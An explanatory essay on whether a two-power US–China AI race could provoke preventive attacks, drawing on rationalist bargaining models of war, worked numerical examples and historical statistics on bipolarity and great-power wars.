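# A two-power AI world: the United States, China and the risk of preventive conflict

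## What a two-power AI world is and why war is feared

A two-power AI world is one in which two states have the most capable artificial intelligence, or something close to it, and no third state can match either of them. In most accounts the two are the United States and China. Political scientists call a system with two great powers bipolar, and the Cold War is the familiar example. AI adds the worry that a modest technical lead might turn, within months or a few years, into a lead in power so large that the weaker side would rather attack than wait for it. No great power is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project for this reason.

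### Blocs and the frontier

A bloc is a state together with the AI companies, allies and computing power that it can direct or rely on. This broad term is useful because private companies, not the government, build the leading systems in the United States. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give three reasons for still treating the companies and the government as one actor. First, the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms, and it has already made awards for military AI to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, it may develop closer ties with the firms later. Third, foreign governments may believe the ties are close even where they are loose. For example, when AlphaGo, a program from the company now called Google DeepMind, became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the company's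 abilities with American state power. The third reason is probably the most important for the question of war, since a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about its rival.

Allies and suppliers belong in the definition because the rivalry extends to where chips are made and whose technology other countries use. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two powers. Both governments also want other countries to build on their technology. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes American and Chinese action plans that both promote open models, and a rivalry that is increasingly about influence over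 the global AI ecosystem.

The AI frontier is the set of the most capable systems at a given date. A near-frontier developer trails it by a short interval, usually months rather than years, though there is no agreed cut-off. AI is harder to measure than an air force, whose planes can be counted. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead even when looking at the same systems.

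A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, but the United States and China are at the forefront. Both have nuclear weapons, so a quarrel between them over AI would matter a great deal. It is less clear whether they are racing. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. Rendall and colleagues find no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They also warn that describing the two countries as racing could lead them to race.

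### From AGI to decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, defines it in similar words. Rendall and colleagues instead require AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that some people mean only AI that can do what a typical person can, and that the definition keeps changing.

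Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It too has no clear threshold. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides' systems.

The argument that this gap could grow quickly rests on automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. If better systems do better research, and so produce still better systems, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

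An example with invented figures shows how a lead of months might widen. Suppose that two blocs advance at the same pace and that one is six months ahead. The leader automates its research first, and its pace rises fivefold. By the time the follower automates, six months later, the leader has done thirty months' work at the old pace, so the gap has grown from six months' progress to thirty. If the follower's pace then rises fivefold as well, it is still six months behind in time, but those six months contain five times as much progress as before. If each improvement also raised the pace further, the gap would keep widening.

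This calculation could be wrong for several reasons. The follower might steal the leader's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, although Delaney notes that a country with less computing power might not stay competitive even with the same models. Faster research also doesn't immediately make a country more powerful. As the sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite insist, new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

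The last step in the most alarming version is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. This is hard to achieve between nuclear powers, because the holder would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear this can be done. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do it, since an attempt to disable every warhead would probably miss some, perhaps dozens. But a government could act on fear of such an advantage even if the advantage is unattainable. It would most fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which a rival uses its advantage to threaten the country's survival.

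### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state with this fear might attack to stop the shift in power before it happens. Such an attack is preventive if the other side is not about to attack. A preemptive attack is a first strike against a side that seems about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy separated the two in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). His later paper *Preventive War* (2011) sums up the preventive logic as "better now than later". Preemptors do not want a war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers want one soon because they expect a worse one if they wait.

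Israel's history includes examples of both preventive and preemptive attack. In 1981 it struck an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Scott Silverstone writes in a paper for the Carnegie Council that Israel feared the long-term consequences of a changed balance of power that included nuclear weapons, which makes the strike preventive. In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran, and on 5 June Israel attacked first. That is the usual example of preemption, though whether an Arab attack was imminent remains in dispute. Governments do not always keep to the distinction. American and Israeli officials called their attack on Iran in February 2026 preemptive, though much of their case concerned the threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

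An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, since training a model is not a step towards an imminent invasion. But it might not be a war. Levy reserves "preventive war" for military force and counts covert action as an alternative to it. Delaney lists actions China might take against American AI, ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. A forecast that one side will "attack" the other's AI is therefore vague unless it specifies the kind of attack.

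### The chain of claims

The fear of war rests on three claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. One bloc takes a lead in AI, and the lead grows.
2. The bloc that is behind expects the leader to dominate it.
3. It acts against the leader's AI project while it still can.

Theorists call the link between the second claim and the third a commitment problem, meaning that the leader cannot credibly promise today that it will not exploit power it will hold later.

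Delaney has given rough odds for a two-power world in which the United States is ahead. They are a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then take hostile action severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats and sabotage will slow AI development without the United States fighting on. The danger of a great war lies mostly in the cases where China attacks and the United States does not back down, which have a probability of about 17% (70% × 60% × 40%). Not all of these cases would be wars, because a cyberattack could cause a six-month delay. All of these numbers are one analyst's judgement.

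Burdette and Demelash are less alarmed about war, which they consider unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If they are right, the leader might attack a rival that was about to catch up, and the chain above covers only part of the danger.

Whichever side is tempted, the chain can break at four links: belief, visibility, the ability to stop the project, and cost.

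Leaders have to believe in the danger before they will fight over it. Rendall and colleagues expect that many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it, and Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that language models will scale to superintelligence. Patell and Guest suggest that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would use one to dominate others. Each doubt weakens the motive to attack, and so does an expectation of catching up later. A RAND study of the same question finds the odds of preventive attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, infers from this that explaining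 powerful AI to leaders could itself raise the risk.

It is harder to judge how well China could see American progress. Delaney expects China to follow it fairly well, because the security of American AI projects is probably too weak to keep Chinese spies out. If AI advances too fast, China may notice too late, and if it advances too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Only a pace in between, which Delaney puts at months to years, would give China both a reason to attack and the time to do it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one. The leading country could also add computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke an attack.

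The attack also has to work, and Mazarr objects that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing power is currently centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, though development could move to hardened underground sites or spread across many places. Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as success, since spoiling one training run is much easier than keeping a great power out of AI for good. Levy notes that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

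The most obvious difference between this case and an attack on a weak state's reactor is the danger to the attacker, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country.

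### Evidence about an event that has not happened

There is no past case to examine, so analysts have to rely on indirect evidence. Theories of war describe when a declining state has a motive to attack, which helps identify the facts about AI that would matter, but they do not give a probability of war. Levy describes the work on preventive war as a set of separate hypotheses more than a developed theory.

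Governments with comparable fears have sometimes attacked and sometimes held back. The United States, for example, did not use force against the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes. These cases are an imperfect guide to AI, because a reactor is one building, while an AI industry is spread across many. Facts about present conditions, such as the size of the gap between the two countries and how exposed their data centres are, do not depend on this comparison, but they can go out of date within months.

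Forecast scenarios describe one possible future step by step. They help expose the assumptions that a path to war requires, but their detail does not make them more likely. Expert assessments weigh many paths at once. Burdette and Demelash, for instance, set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents differing expert views on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

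Game models treat the two states as players with fixed choices and payoffs, and are used to work out what each would rationally do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The result depends on the payoffs the modeller supplies. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

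Wargames and similar exercises use people instead of calculated players. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, and that depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, participants gave this advice with no risk of real retaliation.

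## Why an expected loss of power can make war rational

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops them. His answers, and the models others have built on them, supply the reasoning behind the last claim in the chain, that a state that expects a rival to dominate it might attack instead of bargaining.

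### The bargain that should exist

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players dividing $100. They keep whatever split they agree on. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31 over fighting.

The general case works the same way. Suppose the stake is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and its rival an amount b. Both prefer peace if A's share of the stake lies between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, which is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

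An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides fail to reach a settlement within this range. The absence of a world government is not enough to explain it, and neither is one side's expectation of gaining by fighting. According to Fearon, even an expected decline in power is not enough, because a rising state that is still weak has good reason to offer concessions to a rival that might attack it.

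The argument assumes that leaders do not seek risk for its own sake and that they can divide the stake. The second assumption looks doubtful for AI, since two rivals cannot both hold a decisive strategic advantage over each other. But Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that an indivisible prize does not by itself explain war. The two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

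### What each side hides

The first of Fearon's two main answers is private information. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Rational governments with the same information should not disagree like this, so one of them must know something that the other doesn't. They could in principle share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and each may have military secrets that lose their value once revealed.

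Russia and Japan were in this position in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how good its own largely untested army was. Fearon points out that Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

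Governments comparing AI projects could have the same difficulty. An unreleased model's capabilities are private information, and a demonstration good enough to convince a rival might also reveal what to copy or defend against.

Powell doubts that hidden information alone explains why states fight. In the usual hidden-information models, a state that knows exactly what its adversary requires always prefers to concede it, however much that is. But Britain in the 1930s made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, since both sides usually know each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting.

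### Promises that will not hold

The second answer is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its later strength. This can lead to war even when neither state hides information or makes a mistake. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

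Before 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint there, but clearly no one could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in making it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

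He describes two other situations of this kind. In one, striking first brings such a large advantage that neither side can trust the other to hold back. In the other, the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as high ground on a border, so each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. A deal over advanced AI chips could have this problem.

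Powell shows that the same mechanism is at work in all of these cases. A state that holds its fire hands the first-strike advantage to its rival, and a state that gives up high ground makes its rival stronger in the next round, so both bring about a shift in power against themselves. His general condition for war, even when both sides have full information, is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

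Here B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in future. M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states could each secure by force, and δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much the rising state gains in strength from one period to the next. The right side measures how much value both states together preserve by staying at peace. War follows if the left side is larger than the right.

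In Powell's model of preventive war, if war between very patient states would destroy a tenth of the benefits at stake, the rising state's chance of victory has to jump by more than 11 percentage points to cause one. If war would destroy half of the benefits, no jump is large enough.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, one of them declining, are contesting something worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole future stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5. The winner takes the whole stream, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by c. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c to the declining state.

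If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the entire stake, which the rising state might concede to avoid an attack. From next year, the rising state will offer only what a war would then be worth to the declining state, which is just enough to prevent one. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to q next year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9(10q − c). If 10q − c is negative, it counts as zero, because the rising state cannot take more than everything.

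| Chance of winning next year (q) | Most that waiting is worth | When war pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 5.32 − 0.9c | Never |
| 0.44 | 4.96 − 0.9c | c below 0.4 |
| 0.42 | 4.78 − 0.9c | c below 2.2 |
| 0.40 | 4.60 − 0.9c | c below 4 |
| 0 | 1 | c below 4 |

If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.48, waiting is better whatever the war costs. If it falls to 0.40, war is better when 5 − c > 4.6 − 0.9c, which simplifies to c < 4. Fearon's formula, δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², gives the same answer. Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning, 0.5 and 0.6, so the condition becomes 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 > 0.01c, or 0.04 > 0.01c.

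If c is more than 4, fighting is worth less than 1. Waiting can bring 1 this year alone, so no shift in power is large enough to make war better than waiting.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.50 to 0.40 over five years, by 0.02 a year, the rising state can compensate it at every step, and the declining state never does better by fighting. The same fall in a single year can cause a war. An intelligence explosion therefore worries people who would not worry about ordinary economic growth, because it could cause a large shift in power too quickly for the rising state to compensate its rival.

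The limit of 4 on the cost of war also depends on who sets the terms next year. The calculation above assumes that the rising state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell's general condition is stricter, because it uses the most that the rising state could credibly leave to its rival. If war costs each side c, the rising state could secure 6 − c by force next year and would accept no less, which leaves 4 + c for the declining state. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9(4 + c), and war is the better choice only when c is below about 0.21. Changing only who holds the bargaining power therefore lowers the limit from 4 to about 0.21, which is a reason not to read much into any single threshold.

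So far defeat has meant only losing the stake. A government that fears for its country's survival would add a further loss, L, for being disempowered. Suppose that it suffers this loss if it fights and is defeated, and that if it waits, it is certain to suffer the loss next year, when it also keeps nothing of the stake and cannot fight. Fighting is then worth 5 − c − 0.5L and waiting is worth 1 − 0.9L, so fighting is the better choice when c is below 4 + 0.4L.

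If L is 10, as bad as losing the whole stream a second time, the limit rises from 4 to 8. If L is 100, it rises to 44, so the state would accept damage from war worth more than four times everything in dispute. The limit rises only because the government believes losing would be worse, while the stake and the odds of winning the war stay the same. RAND's study likewise ties the odds of attack to what leaders expect from AGI.

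However, a large L does not always favour war. Suppose the government still expects to lose the stake by waiting, but assigns only a probability r to being disempowered. War is then the better choice when c is below 4 + (0.9r − 0.5)L. If r is less than about 0.56, a larger L makes war less attractive, because war itself has a 50% chance of ending in disempowerment. With r at 0.5 and L at 100, war is not the better choice even if c is zero.

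Nuclear weapons also make war harder to justify, because they raise c. When the losses are very large, fighting makes sense only if disempowerment would be more than about two and a half times as bad as the war, even if waiting is certain to lead to disempowerment. A government could believe that if it thought disempowerment would be permanent and the war survivable. It is much harder to believe if the war would destroy the country.

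### When the shift comes from a choice

In the example, the shift in power happens without either state choosing it, as it might when one economy outgrows another. But a lead in AI comes at least partly from decisions to invest, and a state that expects an attack if it invests may decide not to. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this possibility for nuclear weapons in *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself?* (2010). If the investment is visible and the threat of attack is credible, the threat deters the investment and there is no reason for war. War requires uncertainty about whether one state is investing in secret, so that the other has to decide whether to attack without knowing if it is.

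An attack under these conditions can hit a state that has no programme. Suppose the attacker gains 10 from stopping a real programme and loses 3 by attacking, whether or not the programme exists. It will then attack whenever it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above 30%. If its estimates are accurate, nearly 70% of the attacks it launches just above that threshold will hit states with no programme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that turned out not to be active.

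*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models a different kind of uncertainty. Each state knows that the other is trying to acquire a new military technology, but neither knows when the attempt will succeed. There is some chance of success in each period, and success shifts the balance of power.

If only one state has the technology, it attacks when the shift in power it expects is large and likely enough. Suppose again that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the state would win a war with probability 0.9 while it has a monopoly and 0.5 once its rival catches up. Suppose also that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake every year after a war. Bas and Coe's condition then implies that the monopolist attacks if its rival has more than about an 11% chance of catching up each year. Below that, losing the monopoly is too unlikely in any given year to justify a war,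 even though the shift would be just as large.

Usually a rival's chance of success rises over time, so the monopolist may put off an attack until success looks close. The rival then has a reason to hide its progress, and it may succeed before the monopolist acts. Bas and Coe suggest that this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme. American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by 1953, but they first tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe acknowledge that the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that a war would have done more harm than good.

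War can also break out before either state has the technology. This happens if both can foresee its effects and one is much more likely to get it first, or if they expect a war once one of them has it. In the model, war cannot break out once both have the technology, although the paper's introduction lists this as a possibility. No further shift in power is coming by then, so they can find a settlement that each prefers to fighting.

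AI fits this last part of the model poorly. Two countries that both had AGI would still be developing better systems, so another shift in power might always be coming. Bas and Coe extend their model to repeated new technologies and argue that uncertainty about the next one makes war less likely, since most inventions change the balance of power only a little. Their argument would be reassuring about AI only if governments expected the next system to have a similarly small effect.

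The two models also differ on secrecy. In Debs and Monteiro's model, hidden investment makes war possible, while in Bas and Coe's, hidden progress can make war less likely because the other side doesn't know that success is near. Which model applies depends on what is hidden. The United States and China are both known to have AI programmes, so uncertainty is probably more often about progress, as in Bas and Coe's model. A secret project aimed at superintelligence would be closer to Debs and Monteiro's.

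### Thresholds and what the models omit

A shift in power can be dangerous even if it doesn't reverse the two states' positions. Levy argues that limited shifts are most likely to provoke a preventive response when they cross an important threshold of military power. The clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. In another case, Japan worried in 1904 about how many troops Russia could send east once it had finished the Trans-Siberian railway.

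In Powell's work on bargaining over territory, if each small gain in territory brings only a small gain in strength, the rising state takes a little at a time and its rival never finds it worthwhile to fight. But if the next concession would bring a sudden jump in strength, as control of a mountain pass can, the rival may find it too dangerous to make. Without an obvious threshold of this kind, AI might shift power in small steps, unless leaders come to treat some milestone, such as fully automated AI research, as such a threshold.

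All of these models reduce power to one number, the chance of winning a war. Levy doubts that a single measure can capture the fears that governments act on. Germany in 1914 worried mostly about the size of the Russian army, and Japan in 1941 about its shortage of resources and America's economic strength. The problem is worse for AI, since two governments could agree about whose AI is better and still disagree about how that would affect a war.

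The models also mostly treat each state as a single rational actor. Leaders who start a war suffer the political damage themselves, but they can leave the harm from delay to their successors, and Levy thinks this may restrain elected governments in particular. But he also cites evidence that people take greater risks when they expect to lose, which would make war more tempting to a declining state than it is in the models. Powell adds that a ruling faction may prefer war to a good settlement if victory would help it stay in power.

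Beliefs about a rival's intentions also matter. In the models, a stronger state always uses its strength to demand more, but Levy notes that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a preventive war. Fearon mentions that the rising state may be able to avoid war by limiting its own power or sharing the sources of it, but it would need a way to make that restraint credible.

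Many models also leave out the cost of staying armed. Powell shows that this cost can cause war even without a shift in power, because a state may attack if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race that required ever more spending on computing power could create a similar pressure, though a state would have this reason to attack only if it believed that one war would end the race.

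That belief is questionable. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the commitment problem, as theorists usually present it, explains how a war starts but not how fighting could resolve the problem. In the worked example, the winner takes everything permanently. An attack on data centres would more likely delay the rival, and the attacker would face the same problem again when the rival rebuilt. Bas and Coe leave out such limited attacks for simplicity, because they expect the same causes to produce them. They think a state's choice between a limited attack and a full war depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of each.

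Fearon's conditions also cannot be used to forecast war. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that they are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is close to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

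## Two powers compared with one or with many

The bargaining model includes only a declining state and its rising rival. In practice, other states may profit from their quarrel, join it or restrain it. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued about whether the number of great powers, which they call polarity, affects the risk of war. They call a system with one great power unipolar, one with two bipolar, and one with three or more multipolar.

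### The dispute over polarity

Kenneth Waltz, writing about the Cold War in 1964, argued that a two-power world was more stable than a multipolar one. Each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither dared to launch one. Each had only one serious rival to watch, which left less room for misjudgement. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did after Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. By "stable" Waltz at first meant both lasting and peaceful. He later used the word only for lasting, and in 1993 he called conflating the two meanings a mistake.

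Deutsch and Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). In a two-power world, every quarrel sets the same two camps against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. Among several powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next, so hostility is less likely to harden. A state with four rivals also can't give any of them its full attention, which should slow the arms race between any two.

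Both sides therefore accept that having more powers divides each government's attention. Waltz thought distracted governments make mistakes, while Deutsch and Singer thought governments fixed on a single rival frighten each other. Waltz's point probably matters less for AI than it did for armies. Governments misjudge a rival's AI mainly because nobody can measure it well, even with only one rival to study.

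*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) describes and tests Dale Copeland's theory of what happens when a great power declines. According to the theory, a declining state in a multipolar world will attack only if it has marked military superiority, because a long war against a near-equal would weaken it relative to the states that stayed out. In a two-power world, no third state is strong enough to exploit its exhaustion, so it may attack a rival that is nearly its equal. The rising state has no third state to fear either, so even the prospect of parity alarms the declining one.

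If Copeland is right, two closely matched AI powers are in danger as soon as one expects to fall behind. Lee objects that war between equals need not be long, since a state with a clever plan can defeat an equal quickly. A state with marked superiority should also be able to win concessions without fighting. Nuclear weapons weaken Copeland's theory further, because two countries that could destroy each other have reason to avoid war whether or not a third would profit from it.

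Scholars disagree about how peaceful the world is with one dominant power instead of two. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American superiority made for peace, because no other state could hope to win a contest with the United States and most would prefer to side with it. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but expects other wars. Weaker states cannot be sure what the dominant power will do and have no other great power to protect them, so some arm themselves, and the dominant power may attack to stop them. If it withdraws from world affairs instead, the remaining states may fight each other.

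A bloc that won the AI race could end up in the same position. Even if it only wanted to keep its lead, it might attack any country that tried to build a comparable system, as Burdette and Demelash also warn.

### What the statistics found

Monteiro compares the three kinds of system using the Correlates of War project, a catalogue of wars since 1816. The comparison counts each year once for every great power, so a decade with five great powers is fifty "great-power years". The last column below divides the same wars by calendar years instead.

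| Period | Great-power years | Wars involving a great power | Wars per 100 great-power years | Wars per 100 calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several powers | 791 | 33 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 1946–1989, two powers | 88 | 3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1990–2011, one power | 22 | 4 | 18.2 | 18 |

The unipolar period was by far the most warlike when measured in great-power years (one for each great power in each calendar year), with the United States at war for 13 of the period's 22 years. The multipolar period was the worst when measured in calendar years, with a new war about every four years. The first measure is the better guide to how often a particular great power will have to fight, and the second to how often at least one great power will be at war.

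The two-power period does best on both measures, but it contains only three wars. If wars begin at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for three wars in 44 years runs from one every 70 years to one every five. For four wars in 22 years, it runs from one every 20 years to one every two. These ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The figures also include wars against small states, which are weak evidence about the danger of a war between the United States and China.

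Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* studies the major powers from 1815 to 1965 and separates two meanings of bipolarity. Power is bipolar when two states far outweigh the rest, and alliances are bipolar when most states belong to one of two hostile camps. One often occurs without the other, and the correlation between concentrated power and alliance patterns from 1815 to 1965 was close to zero. In the Second World War there were two camps but more than two great powers, and by the early 1970s there were two superpowers whose camps had loosened.

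Wayman classed power as bipolar when the two strongest states held over half of the major powers' capabilities. Power was bipolar 66% of the time, and 73% of the major powers' wars began in those years, so wars were no rarer than under multipolar power, but they were smaller. Three-quarters of the wars under bipolar power were of low magnitude, measured by how many months each country fought, while three-quarters of those under multipolar power were of high magnitude, including both world wars.

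The results for alliances were mixed. Looser alliance blocs coincided with less war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would predict, but with more war in the nineteenth. Wayman suggests that Waltz was right about power, while Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances. In that case, the safest arrangement is two dominant states without two rigid camps. For AI, that would favour a world in which many countries use both American and Chinese technology over one in which each country has to choose. Wayman warns that the data cannot establish cause, partly because states change their alliances when they expect war.

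Other studies disagree partly because they count differently. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found more war in the twentieth century when there were more blocs, but his measure counts every pair of blocs, however weak. In 1960 a bloc of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, the same effect as adding NATO. The 1950s were one of the most multipolar decades for alliances by that measure, but the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's.

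In *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, Nilsson (2021) studied the length of wars from 1816 to 1992, using five measures of polarity. Wars lasted longer on average when there were more great powers, which fits Wayman's finding about their size.

Copeland's theory did poorly in Lee's test of twelve power shifts between 1860 and 1945. It predicted four outcomes correctly, and Lee estimates that coin tosses would have predicted about three. Ten of the twelve shifts ended in war, but eight of those ten belong to the two world wars, so the sample contains far fewer than twelve separate events. Every case was multipolar, so the test does not cover the theory's claim about two-power worlds.

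The Cold War is the obvious test of that claim. Lee identifies two shifts in power during it, an American decline relative to the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1961 and a Soviet decline from 1970 to 1985, but excludes them because nuclear weapons might complicate the comparison. The declining superpower did not attack the other in either period. Lee argues that military plans matter most. All five declining states that had a plan for a quick victory by surprise or manoeuvre went to war. Such plans may be more relevant to AI than the number of powers, because a government that believed a cyberattack could cripple its rival's AI in a day would have a similar plan.

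The shortage of cases affects all of this research. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) notes that most known systems have been multipolar and that nearly every study relies on the Cold War as its main two-power case. Analysts also classify the same years differently, and three analyses put 1919 in three different categories. Very large wars are also rare. Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, which reports the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's doubts about a long-term decline in war, suggests waiting 150 years after the last major war, until about 2095, to be sure whether war has declined.

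It is therefore impossible to tell whether the Cold War stayed short of a world war because there were two powers or because they had nuclear weapons. The United States and China are also two nuclear powers, but the uncertainty matters because a large AI lead could remove both conditions at once, by leaving one power dominant and threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, even if a superintelligence makes them.

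### Rules, allies and the prize for coming first

Suppose governments agreed to limit the size of AI training runs. In a unipolar world, the dominant power could impose the limit on others, but nobody could hold it to the same rule. In a two-power world, each side could punish the other, but no neutral state would be strong enough to do so. The accuser would therefore have to enforce the limit itself, and its punishment might look like aggression. In a world with several powers, the others could act together against a violator, though each would prefer to leave the burden and danger to the rest.

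Compliance with an agreement is easiest to check when only two states are involved. If each state inspects every other, two states need two sets of inspections, three need six and five need twenty. A common inspectorate could reduce the twenty to five, but all five governments would have to trust it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help to monitor arms control agreements.

When there are only two powers, the weaker one has less opportunity to balance against the leader by making alliances. Suppose that five states hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10% of the world's computing power. The leader has twice as much as the next state, but the other four have 60% between them. If instead one state holds 60% and its only rival holds 40%, the rival has no one left to ally with who could make up the difference. Allies would find it harder to pool AI resources than to combine armies, because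 they would have to share models and secrets that each might later use against the others.

Allies also matter as suppliers. The superpowers Waltz described could restrain their allies because they did not depend on any one of them. Neither AI bloc is that independent, because Taiwan is so important in chip-making. Their situation looks more like the start of the Peloponnesian War, which Wayman uses as an example of a multipolar conflict. Athens could not let Sparta's ally Corinth take the navy of Corcyra, a friendly city, and it ended up at war with Sparta. Taiwan's chip factories could similarly draw the two AI powers into a war, even if they wanted to avoid one over AI itself.

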